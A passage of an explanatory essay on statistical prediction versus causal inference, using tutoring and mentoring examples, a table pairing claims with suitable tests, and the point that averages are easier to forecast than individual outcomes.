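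Suppose, for example, that a randomised trial gives tutoring to 2,000 of 4,000 children, and the tutoring raises their grades by an average of 0.15 points. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, knowing who had tutoring gives an R² of less than 0.02, which would have looked like a failure in the Challenge. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 0.11 to 0.19. The researchers would therefore know the average effect of tutoring quite precisely, even though they could tell almost nothing about how any particular child will do.

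The first reading is stronger against larger claims. An R² of 0.02 is consistent with the claim that tutoring raises grades a little. The claim that family background largely determines a child's grades is harder to defend, since the best model used thousands of facts about each family and removed only a fifth of the squared error. Poor measurement may partly explain that result, as Garip notes, because all the methods made large errors for the same families.

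The third reading is the hardest to test, because someone could explain any failure by saying that lives are unpredictable. A useful theory would have to specify which outcomes are harder to predict than others. For instance, outcomes that build up over many years might be easier to predict than single events, because a single piece of bad luck affects them less. This fits the results of the Challenge, where the best entries predicted grades and material hardship much better than eviction or job loss. But anyone who knows those results could have invented the theory to match them. A fair test would use the theory to rank new outcomes by predictability before checking the ranking in another survey.

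### Matching the test to the claim

A claim about tutoring and a claim about one child's future need different evidence, so researchers should choose a test that could show their claim is wrong.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A model can identify the pupils who will drop out | Forecasts for individual pupils outside the training data, compared with a good benchmark |
| Graduation rates will be lower in some districts than in others | Forecasts of district averages for later pupils |
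| Tutoring raises graduation rates | A randomised trial, then a forecast of the effect in new schools |
| Tutoring works by improving attendance | The same trial with attendance records, and a second trial that improves attendance in another way |

Averages are often much easier to forecast than individual outcomes. Kertész and colleagues trace this observation to the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who found regular yearly patterns in births, marriages and crimes, although nobody could predict who would marry or commit a crime. If children's grades vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average for a random group of 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Averaging over more children doesn't cancel out events that affect everyone at once, such as a pandemic, which can lower a whole country's grades.

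An agency that wants to help people needs to forecast the effects of its help, and forecasts of risk can be a poor substitute. Suppose that mentoring raises the graduation rate from 40% to 42% among high-risk pupils and from 80% to 90% among moderate-risk pupils. A school with 100 mentoring places gains two graduates if it mentors the high-risk group and ten if it mentors the moderate-risk group. A more accurate risk score would only make the school better at finding the pupils who benefit least. To learn which group benefits more, the school would have to offer mentoring at random within each group and compare the graduation rates of pupils who were and were not offered it.

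A claim about a mechanism may need to be tested at the level where the mechanism operates. In the earlier example of a town with too few jobs for its young people, a randomised trial within the town couldn't show whether trained people took jobs that others would otherwise have got. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns, training a fifth of young jobseekers in some and four-fifths in others. If training only changes who gets a fixed number of jobs, total employment will be no higher in the towns that trained more people.
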